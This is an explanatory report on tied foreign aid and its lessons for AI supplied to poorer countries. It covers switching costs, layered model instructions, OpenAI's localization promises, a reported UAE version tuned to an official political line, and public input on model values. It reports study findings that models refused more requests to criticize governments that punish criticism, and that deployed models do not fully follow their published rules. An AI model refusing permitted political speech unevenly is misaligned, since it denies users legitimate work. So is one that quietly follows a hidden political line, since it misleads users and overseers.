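A weak negotiating agent could make the health ministry overpay by accident, whereas donors have made poorer countries overpay on purpose, by giving them aid that they had to spend with the donor's own companies. Economists have studied the cost of this tied aid since the 1960s, so it is a useful guide to what happens when a donor also chooses the supplier.

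### Formal and informal tying

Suppose a foreign government gives the ministry $10 million for clinic computers. The aid is formally tied if the grant agreement requires the ministry to buy them in the donor's country or in a short list of countries. Oxfam America notes that American foreign aid law has had a "Buy American" section since 1961.

Aid is informally tied if the ministry may buy from anyone but the donor arranges the purchase so that its own firms tend to win. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose Development Assistance Committee sets rules for aid donors, gives two examples in *Untying ODA*. A donor might publish the call for bids only in its own language, or write technical specifications that few foreign firms can meet. An AI tender that required software only one cloud company sells would have the same effect.

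Informal tying is hard to prove, because a company from the donor country may have made the best offer. According to the OECD's *2022 Report on the Implementation of the DAC Recommendation on Untying ODA*, donors awarded 52 percent of the value of their reported contracts in 2019 and 2020 to suppliers at home. For Australia's contracts in the poorest countries, the share was more than 99 percent. But 70 percent of those contracts were for work in small neighbouring island states, where few local firms could bid, and many of the winning Australian suppliers were foreign-owned.

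The home share also falls as recipients get richer, from 55 percent of contract value in the poorest countries to 18 percent in upper-middle-income ones. A shortage of local competitors in the poorest countries probably explains part of this, and the governments of richer recipients may also be better at insisting on open bidding.

### The 15 to 30 percent estimate

Most writers on tied aid repeat that tying raises costs by 15 to 30 percent. The figure comes from a review of about thirty years of research that the Dutch economist Catrinus Jepma wrote for the OECD in 1991. The usual way to measure the cost is to compare what the recipient paid under tied aid with the open-market price of a similar purchase (Clay, Geddes and colleagues, *The Developmental Effectiveness of Untied Aid*, 2008).

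If the donor's suppliers charge 20 percent more than others, the ministry's grant buys computers that would otherwise cost

$10 million / 1.2 = $8.33 million

The other $1.67 million is a subsidy from the donor's taxpayers to the donor's companies, although the donor reports all $10 million as aid.

A mark-up takes away a larger share of the aid when the money is lent rather than given. Suppose the $10 million is a cheap loan, and the repayments are worth $6.5 million in today's money. If the ministry can buy from any supplier, the loan includes a gift of $3.5 million. With the same 20 percent mark-up, the ministry gets computers worth $8.33 million for its $6.5 million, so the gift shrinks to $1.83 million. A mark-up of about 54 percent would reduce the gift to zero.

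Jepma regarded the estimates as rough. Researchers often lacked good price data, and they couldn't measure the effect of informal tying they didn't know about. They also had to guess what the recipient would have bought without the aid. If the ministry had already planned to spend $10 million of its own on the donor's computers, it can use the grant for that and spend its own money wherever it likes, so the tying costs it nothing.

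Other weaknesses make the range too low, because some of the studies found much higher mark-ups and the range counts only the price. Clay and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower limit. Studies after 1991 often found mark-ups above 20 percent, while project managers in one survey put the extra cost at 5 to 25 percent. Mark-ups were especially high for one-off purchases and for goods that involved more technology, and a national AI system would be both.

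The OECD still uses Jepma's range, but the purchases behind it are more than 35 years old and include no cloud contracts, so it would be a mistake to apply it directly to AI. Tying adds nothing to the price if the donor's companies already make the best offer, and American companies make most of the strongest models. The ministry might pay no mark-up at first, but it would start to lose money if a rival from outside the donor country overtook its supplier and the terms kept the ministry from switching.

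### Costs outside the price

The computers may arrive late, be the wrong kind, or need parts that nobody in the country sells. Clay and colleagues mention the familiar example of donated machinery that lies broken while its owners wait for spares or a foreign technician.

These costs multiply when several donors each tie their aid. Suppose each brand of hospital scanner needs its own $50,000 stock of parts and $30,000 training course for technicians. If four donors supply four brands, the ministry pays $320,000 for parts and training instead of the $80,000 it would pay with a single brand, even if every scanner was free. With AI, one donor might supply a malaria assistant and another a pregnancy assistant, and the ministry's three programmers would have to connect both to the same patient records.

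Tying can also change what a government asks for. Clay and colleagues report that recipients learn to request projects in the fields where donors like to spend. A ministry that mainly needs nurses may apply for a chatbot because foreigners are offering one. The chatbot may still be better than nothing, but the ministry's own priorities come second.

It is harder to show that all this slows a country's growth. Ganga (2025), in *Ties That Bind*, analyzed data on 157 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found that tied aid was associated with less growth than untied aid. The study used statistical methods meant to account for the possibility that slow growth also affects tying. Such methods are never entirely convincing across so many countries, though the result agrees with the evidence on prices.

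### American food aid

Tying has been particularly expensive for food aid. For decades the United States mainly sent its own crops, and American law has long reserved at least half of the cargo for American-flagged ships, which usually cost more to hire. Congress has since allowed more buying abroad, but the OECD noted in 2022 that American policy still generally required farm products for aid to come from the United States.

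Clay and colleagues put the extra cost of tied food aid at 40 percent or more. Food that agencies bought in the recipient country typically cost 40 percent less than food delivered from a donor country, and food from elsewhere in the region cost 30 percent less. To see what this means for hungry people, assume that food from the donor costs $1,000 a tonne on arrival:

| Where the agency buys | Cost per tonne | Food for $10 million |
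|---|---|---|
| Donor country | $1,000 | 10,000 tonnes |
| Neighbouring country | $700 | about 14,300 tonnes |
| Recipient country | $600 | about 16,700 tonnes |

Shipping also takes time, and in a famine the delay can matter more than the price. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that food bought in Africa reached the African countries it studied more than 100 days sooner than food from America.

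There is weaker evidence for another criticism, that free American grain ruins local farmers by lowering the price of their crops. According to figures that Clay and colleagues cite, each tonne of food aid displaced about 0.6 tonnes of imports when it was sold in local markets and about 0.3 tonnes when agencies gave it directly to people. Much of the lost business therefore belonged to foreign exporters, and some of the food went to people who could not have bought any.

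In 2005, the economists Awudu Abdulai, Christopher Barrett and John Hoddinott found that households in rural Ethiopia that received food aid seemed at first to farm less. Most of the difference disappeared once the economists accounted for factors such as a household's land size and location, because aid had gone to families who would have farmed less anyway. Many poor farmers also buy more food than they sell, so lower food prices help them.

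Clay and colleagues found that local buying encouraged local food processing and led traders to offer better-quality grain, but farmers may gain little that lasts if agencies buy only now and then. A large purchase after a bad harvest could also raise prices for everyone else.

People similarly complain that free foreign AI will put local developers out of business. The food studies are a reason to check what the free product replaces. A free English-language model might take customers from a firm in Nairobi, but a good Hausa assistant might replace nothing, because nobody was selling one.

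### What the untying rules changed

In April 2001 the OECD's Development Assistance Committee agreed to untie most aid to the least developed countries, a United Nations category of the poorest. The committee has since extended this agreement, the *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001). It removed the minimum contract size in 2006, added heavily indebted poor countries in 2008, and in 2018 added the remaining low-income countries and some others that rely on the World Bank's cheapest loans. A 2026 revision put more emphasis on local suppliers.

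The recommendation isn't legally binding, and it doesn't cover food aid, humanitarian aid or "free-standing technical co-operation" (training and advice that isn't part of an investment project). Japan has reserved the right to tie the aid it gives to most of the countries added to the recommendation since 2001. In 2020 the recommendation covered only $29 billion, or a fifth of the committee's bilateral aid (aid from one government to another country). Donors reported 91.5 percent of the covered aid as untied, compared with 82.3 percent of all bilateral aid.

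Much AI assistance would probably fall into these gaps. If a donor sent advisers to teach the ministry's staff to use one company's model, this would look like technical co-operation, and if the company gave the model away, it would not be government aid.

Formal tying became less common. The untied share of bilateral aid rose from 46 percent around 2000 to 82 percent in 2008, according to the OECD's *Untying Aid*, which summarizes an evaluation the committee commissioned. That evaluation, ODI's *Untying aid*, by Clay, Geddes and Natali, examined 21 projects in Burkina Faso, Ghana, Laos, South Africa, Vietnam and Zambia, mostly for water and sanitation. The OECD called the overall picture positive, "with important qualifications". Donors had described all 21 projects as at least partly untied, so the evaluation could show how untying worked in practice but was less suited to measuring what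 tying would have cost.

Progress since then has been slight. *Aid off course*, a report from Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, finds that the tied share of bilateral aid stayed mostly between 16 and 19 percent from 2010 to 2023. Donors' reporting also distorts the trend. Oxfam America cites a survey in which the untied share of American aid seemed to rise from 7 to 74 percent in two years, largely because record-keeping improved.

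Even when donors drop the formal rule, local companies mostly win small contracts. In 2019 and 2020, suppliers in the countries that the recommendation covers won 44 percent of the contracts but only 13 percent of the money. The ministry could expect something similar with AI, where a local firm might translate the training manual while a foreign one gets the contract for the data center.

### Does tying keep aid popular?

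Donors defend tying by arguing that voters may accept foreign aid more readily if it supports jobs at home and if people abroad can see who paid for it. A tied grant that buys $8.33 million of computers is better for the ministry than an untied grant that the donor's parliament votes down. Some economists add that tying makes it harder for corrupt officials to divert the money, since the donor pays a supplier it knows.

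The argument holds only if untying reduces support for aid, and Clay and colleagues found no apparent sign that it does. They also found that tying did little for employment or exports in donor countries, though it could be worth a lot to particular firms. Those firms have good reason to lobby. *Political Power and Aid Tying Practices in the Development Assistance Committee Countries* describes lobbying over aid contracts as common, because foreign aid is big business for many companies.

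Tying can also make aid less popular. In Britain, a scandal in the 1990s over aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia strengthened the case for untying. Norway later cancelled debts from a campaign to export Norwegian ships to developing countries, and accepted that it had lent irresponsibly.

The cuts of 2025 are a further reason for doubt. OECD (2026) reports that aid from committee members and associates fell by 23.1 percent that year, to $174.3 billion. The United States, which *Aid off course* describes as by far the worst offender on tying among the largest donors, gave $29.0 billion and fell just behind Germany. Decades of contracts for American farmers, shippers and consultants did not protect its aid programme, though the cuts had many causes and a fully untied programme might have shrunk even more.

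### American AI packages

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export complete packages of American AI. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes the same aim in the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for exporting the full American "technology stack". The stack includes chips, data centers, models and applications.

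Under the order, each group of companies puts together a package, names the countries it hopes to sell it to, and says who will build, own and run the data centers. The Commerce Department can select packages for support from federal agencies, including loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risks. All packages must comply with American export controls.

These conditions resemble formal tying because the government's help is for an American package, and a group of companies decides what goes into it. The ministry can refuse the whole package. Judging by the programme's purpose, it probably can't spend the American loan on a Chinese model running in a neighbouring country's data center. The order doesn't require companies to help a customer leave, such as by handing over data in a usable form or letting it keep a model it has retrained.

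A loan at close to market rates doesn't count as aid under the OECD's definition, so the untying rules would not apply to it. The ministry would have the restrictions of tied aid with little subsidy to offset them. It might still accept, because commercial banks often charge poorer countries far more, and because three programmers can deal with one supplier more easily than with five.

### Credits and free subscriptions

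Companies also give AI away directly. In November 2025 OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. At about the same time, Google offered customers of the Indian phone company Jio eighteen free months of its own paid plan. Start-ups can get cloud credits, which work like vouchers. Google's programme has offered young AI companies up to $350,000 in credits over two years.

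A credit is about as tied as a gift can be, since Google's credit can't be spent at Amazon. But the company pays for it and is open about its purpose, and the user owes nothing if she stops when the free period ends. It also costs the company much less than its face value. If Google spends $150,000 (an invented figure) to provide $350,000 of computing, the start-up should value that computing at what it would have paid elsewhere, which could be less than either amount.

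Google, Amazon and Microsoft all said in 2024 that they would stop charging departing customers to transfer data out of their clouds, which has made the data easier to move. But if the ministry pays to retrain a closed model on its clinical records, the retrained version normally stays on the company's servers and the ministry can't take it to a rival.

### Chinese infrastructure finance

The Export-Import Bank of China lends below market rates for projects abroad. Its standard terms call for a Chinese contractor and at least half of purchases from China. These terms formally tie the loans, and China is not a member of the committee that made the untying rules. The OECD's summary of the 2009 evaluation listed non-members' largely tied funding among the main challenges.

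Senegal, a lower-middle-income country, opened a national data center in 2021 with a Chinese loan and equipment from Huawei. The president then told the government to move its data there from servers abroad. The tied loan therefore gave Senegal some control over its data. Senegal will still have the building and machines when the finance ends, but it will also still have the debt and will probably need Huawei for parts and upgrades.

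The full terms of such loans are often secret. Anna Gelpern and colleagues studied 100 Chinese loan contracts in 2021 and found that every contract in their sample signed by a Chinese state lender since 2014 contained or referred to a confidentiality clause. It is therefore hard to say whether, or how often, these loans restrict a borrower's choice of AI model.

Chinese equipment isn't necessarily overpriced. The OECD found that Chinese companies were among the most successful bidders from developing countries for contracts funded by untied aid from other donors, mainly Japan, France and Germany. A company that wins open competitions may charge no mark-up under a tied loan, although it has less reason to keep its price down.

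The table compares the three kinds of offer. "Inferred" marks an answer that follows from how the finance or the technology works rather than from a published condition.

| | American AI package | Credits or free subscription | Chinese infrastructure loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The buyer, perhaps with an American government loan | The company, then the user | The borrowing government |
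| Who chooses the supplier? | The companies that assemble the package | The company giving the credit | Mostly the lender, through its purchasing rules |
| Can data be moved? | Inferred: depends on the contract | Usually | Inferred: yes, if the government owns the data center |
| Can a retrained model be moved? | Inferred: only if its weights are open | Only if its weights are open | Inferred: only if its weights are open |
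| What happens when support ends? | Inferred: any debt remains and hosted services could stop | The user pays or loses access | The debt remains; inferred: so does the need for parts |

### What it costs to switch

A supplier doesn't need a rule to keep a customer who would find it expensive to leave. Imagine that the ministry takes a free model for two years. When the free period ends, a rival offers an equally good service for $900,000 a year. To move, the ministry would have to rebuild the links to its patient records, test the new model against national guidelines and retrain 5,000 nurses, which would cost another $900,000. The most the first supplier can charge before the ministry gains by leaving is

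p = r + S / T

where r is the rival's yearly price, S the cost of switching and T the length of the new contract in years. For a three-year contract this comes to $1.2 million a year. That is a third more than the rival charges, and slightly above the top of Jepma's range.

The ministry might still have been right to accept the free model. The two free years saved it the $1.8 million the rival would have charged, and it would have to pay the extra $300,000 a year for six years to cancel that saving. With an ordinary tied grant, the recipient pays the mark-up from the start.

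Falling AI prices make the problem worse, because the cost of retraining nurses doesn't fall with them. If the rival's price dropped to $90,000 a year and switching still cost $900,000, the first supplier could charge $390,000 a year, more than four times the rival's price. The ministry would be paying less than before and might not realize how much of the saving it was missing.

Open weights can make switching models much easier. Uganda's Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models on China's Qwen 3, but Munga reports that Sunbird used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run, fitted on phones and could handle speech, which helps users who don't read well. Sunbird didn't need anyone's permission to change from a Chinese base to an American one. If a donor had offered to fund Sunflower on condition that it use one of these models, the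 developers would have had to turn down the money to keep their choice of model.

Even with a closed model, the ministry can keep most of what it needs for the next model by storing its retraining records, corrected answers and test questions on its own machines. If that reduced the cost of switching from $900,000 to $150,000, the first supplier could charge at most $50,000 a year more than the rival, or less than 6 percent on the original prices.

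## Who decides what values a local model follows

Before the health ministry can store corrected answers for its next model, somebody has to decide which answers are correct. The national guidelines settle most questions about malaria drugs. But if an unmarried girl of 17 asks the clinic's chatbot how to avoid getting pregnant, her mother, the health minister, a local bishop and an engineer at the AI company might each want it to give a different answer.

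A model's value specification is the set of written rules and training choices that determine how it handles such questions. It usually has several authors, who work at different times and often can't see what the others have written.

### From the supplier's rules to the user's screen

| Layer | Who decides | Who can see the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's fixed rules | The company | Everyone, if the company publishes them |
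| Legal requirements | Lawmakers, regulators and courts, as the company's lawyers read them | Anyone can usually read the law, but not the lawyers' reading of it or an official's private request |
| Further training | The company's engineers, perhaps with examples from the client | The engineers and sometimes the client; outsiders can only test the finished model |
| Standing instructions | The company, then the ministry or its contractor | Mostly the people who wrote them |
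| User settings | The nurse or patient, within the limits above | The user |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out one company's version of this chain. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come second, and OpenAI can vary them between products or for users of different ages. Instructions from the developer, who builds a service on the model, come third, followed by the user's instructions. Guidelines on matters such as style come last, and the model may drop them if the context calls for it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one.

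If the ministry built its chatbot on an OpenAI model, the ministry would be the developer. It could tell the model to discuss contraception only with married adults, and the girl normally wouldn't see this instruction and could not override it by asking again. The ministry may not know about system messages that OpenAI has added. If the chatbot refuses to answer her, neither she nor the ministry's programmers can be sure whose rule caused the refusal.

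OpenAI gives developers wide freedom partly because it expects users to switch to a competitor if a developer restricts them too much. That is plausible for a shopping assistant, but a clinic's chatbot may have no competitor in the girl's language.

Further training is the hardest layer to inspect because its effects are spread across billions of parameters, whereas a standing instruction is text that the ministry could publish or a journalist could obtain. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Models sometimes refused to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but then wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles.

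Published rules are also limited because they describe what a company intends. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to it, and staff from a range of departments approve the final text.

### What OpenAI promises about localization

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments data centers and localized versions of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, partner countries would help pay for the infrastructure, and OpenAI would work with the US government to decide where to deploy its technology. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase. It was not yet clear how much OpenAI would let governments customize ChatGPT.

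OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) proposes adapting the company's global model to local languages, laws and cultural norms, because few countries can develop a frontier model. OpenAI sets some limits that apply to every deployment, whoever runs it. It will not allow its models to enable severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to erode participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

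The company makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. OpenAI says a localized version may sound different but must give the same facts, with the same balance between them. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. ChatGPT will also label anything it has added.

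These promises are useful, but the exception for legal requirements is large. If a minister privately asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing contraception, the company's rules would require it to refuse. If parliament passed a law requiring this, OpenAI could comply and add a notice. The remaining facts would then be less balanced, whatever the policy intends. The notice would still help the girl a good deal, because she would know there was something to look for elsewhere.

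The ministry's chatbot might not even show the girl the notice. OpenAI encourages developers, and organizations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to keep the consumer promises, but generally doesn't require it. It reasons that anybody can turn to ordinary ChatGPT for a transparent version. This assumes that she has her own phone and a connection, and knows the clinic's chatbot is leaving something out.

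The first pilot is in Estonia, a high-income country, where OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT to the national curriculum and local teaching methods. By May 2026 the school version had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI (2026), though the company still described localizing the tools as part of the next phase. OpenAI is studying the effects on learning with the University of Tartu and Stanford, and has promised to publish the findings. The school version is a subscription run by an organization, so the stronger promises made to consumers don't automatically cover it. This probably matters little for mathematics lessons but would matter more for history or sex education, where it is not yet clear from the Estonian pilot how OpenAI would handle a government's demands.

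### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Semafor reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE government. G42 is an AI company whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother. The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The public would keep the global version, with notices where Emirati law blocked an answer.

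This is one unnamed person's account of what the customer wanted, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. But the company's published rules might have allowed it to agree. Objectivity is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to compromise objectivity covers only its own products. The ban on manipulation applies everywhere, but OpenAI decides what counts as manipulation. A tool that follows the official line would be far more worrying if it answered schoolchildren's questions about a jailed critic than if it drafted ministers' speeches, which is roughly what a press officer does.

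The partnership has since grown. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in front of the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, according to a state news agency report in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). One turns government regulations into a form that AI can read, so that it can help officials check permit applications. The first pilot is already running on food imports, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. Under another of the agreements, which runs for five years, a G42 subsidiary will help OpenAI supply its models to public agencies, companies and schools.

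The state agency's report doesn't mention a politically tuned ChatGPT, and outsiders have no way to tell whether one is in use. An official handling a rice shipment can find the rule behind an assessment, but a pupil who gets an answer about the monarchy may have no similar way to check it.

### What a poorer country could bargain for

The UAE had bargaining power because it had a lot to offer. An Emirati investment fund bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was seeking a further $50 billion. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, the UAE is one of only three regions where customers can keep OpenAI's processing local, along with the United States and Europe. The Emiratis also have an alternative to OpenAI. In July 2026, G42 joined an alliance for open models started by the chipmaker Nvidia, according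 to *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026).

Estonia is much smaller but bargained well. It wanted a European chatbot and negotiated with the French company Mistral AI, but Mistral's product was not ready, according to The Innovator. Estonia then required OpenAI and Google to sign agreements to manage data in line with Europe's privacy rules. An education official said Estonia would negotiate with any European company whose model met its criteria.

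The health ministry has no investment fund and no backing from a bloc like the European Union, but poorer countries can still get adapted products. In Jordan, which the World Bank moved down to the lower-middle-income group in 2023, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers have used an AI assistant called Siraj through OpenAI's education programme. OpenAI reports those numbers but doesn't say who decided how Siraj handles religion or politics.

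Whether the ministry can get a model with its own rules depends partly on how much revenue the company would receive. Suppose training and testing that version would cost the company $2 million. At the prices assumed earlier, the company would receive $1.25 million a year from the ministry's nurses using a strong model, and might recover its costs in a few years. With the cheap model it would receive only $8,750 a year and would probably offer its standard rules instead. Several ministries could share the cost of a Swahili version, but they would then have to agree on its rules, including what it tells unmarried teenagers.

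Weak bargaining power also has an advantage for some citizens, because a poor government that can't get its parliament's rules into the model can't make the model praise the president. But if companies sell influence over the model's values to whoever can pay, a rich monarchy will get more influence than a poor democracy.

The ministry could start with requests that the supplier could easily meet. It could ask for the omission notices that OpenAI promises in consumer ChatGPT, a list of the changes the supplier has made for the country, and permission to publish all the standing instructions.

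### Five authors and one question

In this example, the law allows a clinic to advise the girl, many people disapprove, and the national guidelines don't mention unmarried teenagers. The table gives informed guesses about what she would get from each of five possible authors.

| Author | Likely answer | How someone could change a bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Accurate general information and advice to see a health worker | Company staff revise it, perhaps after complaints |
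| The government | Whatever the minister is willing to defend, with details of local clinics | A new minister or a court orders a change |
| An elected body | Whatever a majority of members will vote for | Members hold another debate and vote |
| A citizens' panel | A compromise that comes with reasons | A later panel reconsiders it, if somebody pays for one |
| Local developers | It depends on whose model she finds | Another group releases a different version |

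The company's staff would have to decide whether contraception is safety-critical information, and how to reconcile their answer with OpenAI's extra safeguards for users under 18. They would probably treat a girl asking about it in a poorer country much as they treat a girl in Boston, which counts in their favour. But they don't know which local clinic will turn her away, and people in her country can't vote them out.

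The ministry knows the clinics and which contraceptives they have in stock. It could also change the instruction in minutes, without telling anyone, after an angry sermon or a cabinet reshuffle. Silence is safer for a minister, who risks a scandal by helping unmarried teenagers and seldom gets the blame for a pregnancy that better advice would have prevented.

A parliament has to debate in public and record its votes. It is too slow to write rules for every question, but it could decide who is entitled to advice and leave the wording to others. Some citizens may be reluctant to accept its authority. In a 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, 36.6 percent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries thought AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. The sample was not nationally representative. The girl also objects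 that she can't vote because she is 17.

A panel drawn by lottery could hear from doctors, religious leaders and teenagers before deciding. If unmarried teenage girls make up 4 percent of the population, a panel of 50 will include two on average, and about one panel in eight will have none. Many panels also exclude minors. Organizers would need to reserve seats for the people the rule affects most, or at least invite them to testify.

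Local developers who modify open weights could write the answer in words the girl and her friends use. Sahasranamam's *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI* cites Masakhane, an African research initiative that builds community-centred values such as Ubuntu into its work. A church hospital and a women's organization could each run a version, so families would have a choice. But nobody elected these developers either, and the girl may not know whose views shaped the version on her phone.

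OpenAI has put the text of its *Model Spec* in the public domain, so a local team could rewrite the passages on teenagers and publish the changes. Getting a model to follow the new text is harder, because open-weight models keep behaviors from their original training. In the Oversight Board's test, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of requests to criticize governments that punish political criticism, but none of the requests to criticize governments that tolerate it. A developer who doesn't test for this pattern could pass it on unintentionally.

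The five authors can also share the work. Parliament could decide who may get advice, a panel could propose the wording, and the ministry's doctors could check that it is medically correct. With several authors, it is harder to tell who is to blame for a bad answer, so the ministry should publish the full text and name the body that approved each part.

### What happens when companies ask the public

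In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-known early experiment in letting the public choose a model's values. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), that model performed as well as or even better than one trained on the company's own principles. Public input therefore needn't make a model worse, but the experiment was limited to one rich country.

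OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a wider survey two years later, in which the company asked over 1,000 people how its models should behave. They largely agreed with OpenAI's rules, and the company changed some rules where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 percent and says that participants came originally from more than 50 countries. That count may include people who have since moved, such as a Nigerian-born accountant living in London. The overall agreement figure can also hide strong disagreement within a small group. It would still be about 80 percent if a tenth of the participants rejected every rule and the rest agreed 89 percent of the time.

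Surveys record opinions that people may have formed on the spot. A deliberative poll surveys people, has them discuss the subject with the help of briefing materials and experts, and surveys them again. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberative poll that began with 1,068 respondents. The researchers placed 570 of them in either the discussion group or a comparison group, and 271 completed the survey after deliberating. This shows that organizers can run such a poll in a lower-middle-income country. However, the people who stay to the end may be unusually interested in AI and may have more free time than a farmer or a nurse.

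Critics of participation worry that hostile groups will take it over. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens repeatedly draft, test and revise the rules of a national model. In its test of this danger, the rules stayed stable even when half of the citizens were acting in bad faith, provided that people of good intent held 75 percent of the committee's seats. A committee of 20 drawn by lottery from such a population would have at least 15 well-meaning members only about 2 percent of the time. Organizers would therefore have to screen people, which would give whoever does the screening a good deal of power over the rules.

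Officials can also listen to the public and change nothing. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares governments' consultations on AI, concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. It uses a scale of participation that runs from giving people information to letting them make the final decision. OpenAI's survey was a consultation on that scale, because the company kept the final decision. A ministry that sets up a panel should announce beforehand where the panel falls on the scale, and should explain in public why it rejects any recommendation.

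Researchers have also tested whether a model can adopt a country's outlook on request. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with national surveys of values. Without instructions about culture, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to the local average for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. So a single sentence can partly adapt a model to a culture, at least on survey questions. But if half of a country's people approve of contraceptive advice for the girl and half strongly object, the average answer is lukewarm and matches almost nobody's view.

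People may also want different rules for themselves than for everyone else. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) therefore asked 51 online participants which of two sets of principles they would choose personally and which they would choose to govern AI for the US population. The distinction would be useful for the ministry's question, because a mother might want a stricter chatbot for her own daughter and still think that other people's daughters should get advice.

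### Universal rights and local self-rule

Some people think a few rules should be the same in every country, whoever writes the rest. They usually start from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. The Oversight Board points out that UN principles on business and human rights apply to companies as well. Under these principles, a company should look for ways to honour human rights when a government's demands conflict with them.

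The board's experiment suggests that one country's censorship can affect people elsewhere. Researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places, along with other political questions, and collected 13,524 responses. The models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and poems about places that tolerate criticism, such as Chile and Japan, and 34 percent of those about places that punish it, which included Cambodia, the only poorer country in the sample. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of those countries' laws applied.

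The researchers could not tell whether training data, company policy or something else caused the gap, and they tested only in English and outside the companies' own apps. But the differences between models show that a supplier can avoid it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent of requests about the first group and 59 percent about the second, while GPT-5.2 refused 23 and 24 percent, and two other models refused none.

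Supporters of local self-rule reply that someone must still interpret a universal floor, and at present a few American companies mostly do so. The Collective Intelligence Project warns in *Democracy and AI* that, without alternatives, "private defaults become global rules". Even a neutral default involves choices. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says ChatGPT should help users explore several perspectives on matters where cultural views compete, but someone has to decide which matters those are. If the girl's medical question about how to avoid pregnancy is treated as a cultural one, she may get a survey of views on premarital sex.

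The complaint about foreign values is weaker where a government has itself accepted the rule. Cambodia, Thailand and Turkey have ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have done neither. The treaties are less clear on contraception. The UN committee that interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child has told governments that adolescents should get contraceptive advice without a parent's consent, but its comments are not binding and many governments disagree.

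Self-rule also does not settle who speaks for the country. Albergotti describes a possible future in which a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ content, and a user who asks about gay rights learns only that the request breaks the law. A gay man in that country is as local as the legislators who passed the ban. So are religious minorities, and speakers of small languages whom the majority may hardly have thought about.

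A voting rule can give such groups some protection. Suppose that 85 percent of citizens belong to a majority faith and 15 percent to a minority one, and that a panel considers two rules for religious questions:

| Proposed rule | Majority in favour | Minority in favour | All citizens in favour | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the majority's faith | 90% | 10% | 78% | 0.09 |
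| Ask which tradition the user follows | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.525 |

An ordinary vote would favour the first rule. The cross-group score favours the second because it multiplies together the shares of each group that agree (0.9 × 0.1 for the first rule). Polis, the online platform that Anthropic used in 2023, has a similar measure. Such a measure helps only groups whose members take part, and it gives any united group something close to a veto, which a small sect could use to block the girl's advice.

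For this reason voting rules can't replace the floor entirely. A sensible floor would include the information people need to protect their health and criticize their rulers, and a notice whenever the model leaves something out. Local authors would decide most other things, such as the wording, the examples and where to send people for help. The girl would then get accurate information about contraception, while a parliament or panel could decide whether the chatbot also encourages her to talk to a parent. If the chatbot withholds this information, she may have a child she didn't want, which is a much greater harm than the offence others take at the answer. Some parents will still see the requirement to answer her as a foreign victory over local values.

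### Who decides what is too dangerous

The list of dangerous abilities depends partly on value judgments, although companies and governments often treat it as a technical matter, separate from disputes about sex or religion. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose losses should count.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the strongest biology functions would help the national tuberculosis laboratory save 200 lives a year. Supplying them would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, so the expected loss is 100 lives. Let *w* be the weight that someone gives to a death in a catastrophe compared with an ordinary death. Supplying the functions is then worthwhile if

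200 > 100*w*

which means that *w* must be below 2. Someone who counts all deaths equally would supply them. Someone else might set *w* at 3, because an epidemic can also bring down hospitals and governments, and would refuse. They agree about every fact.

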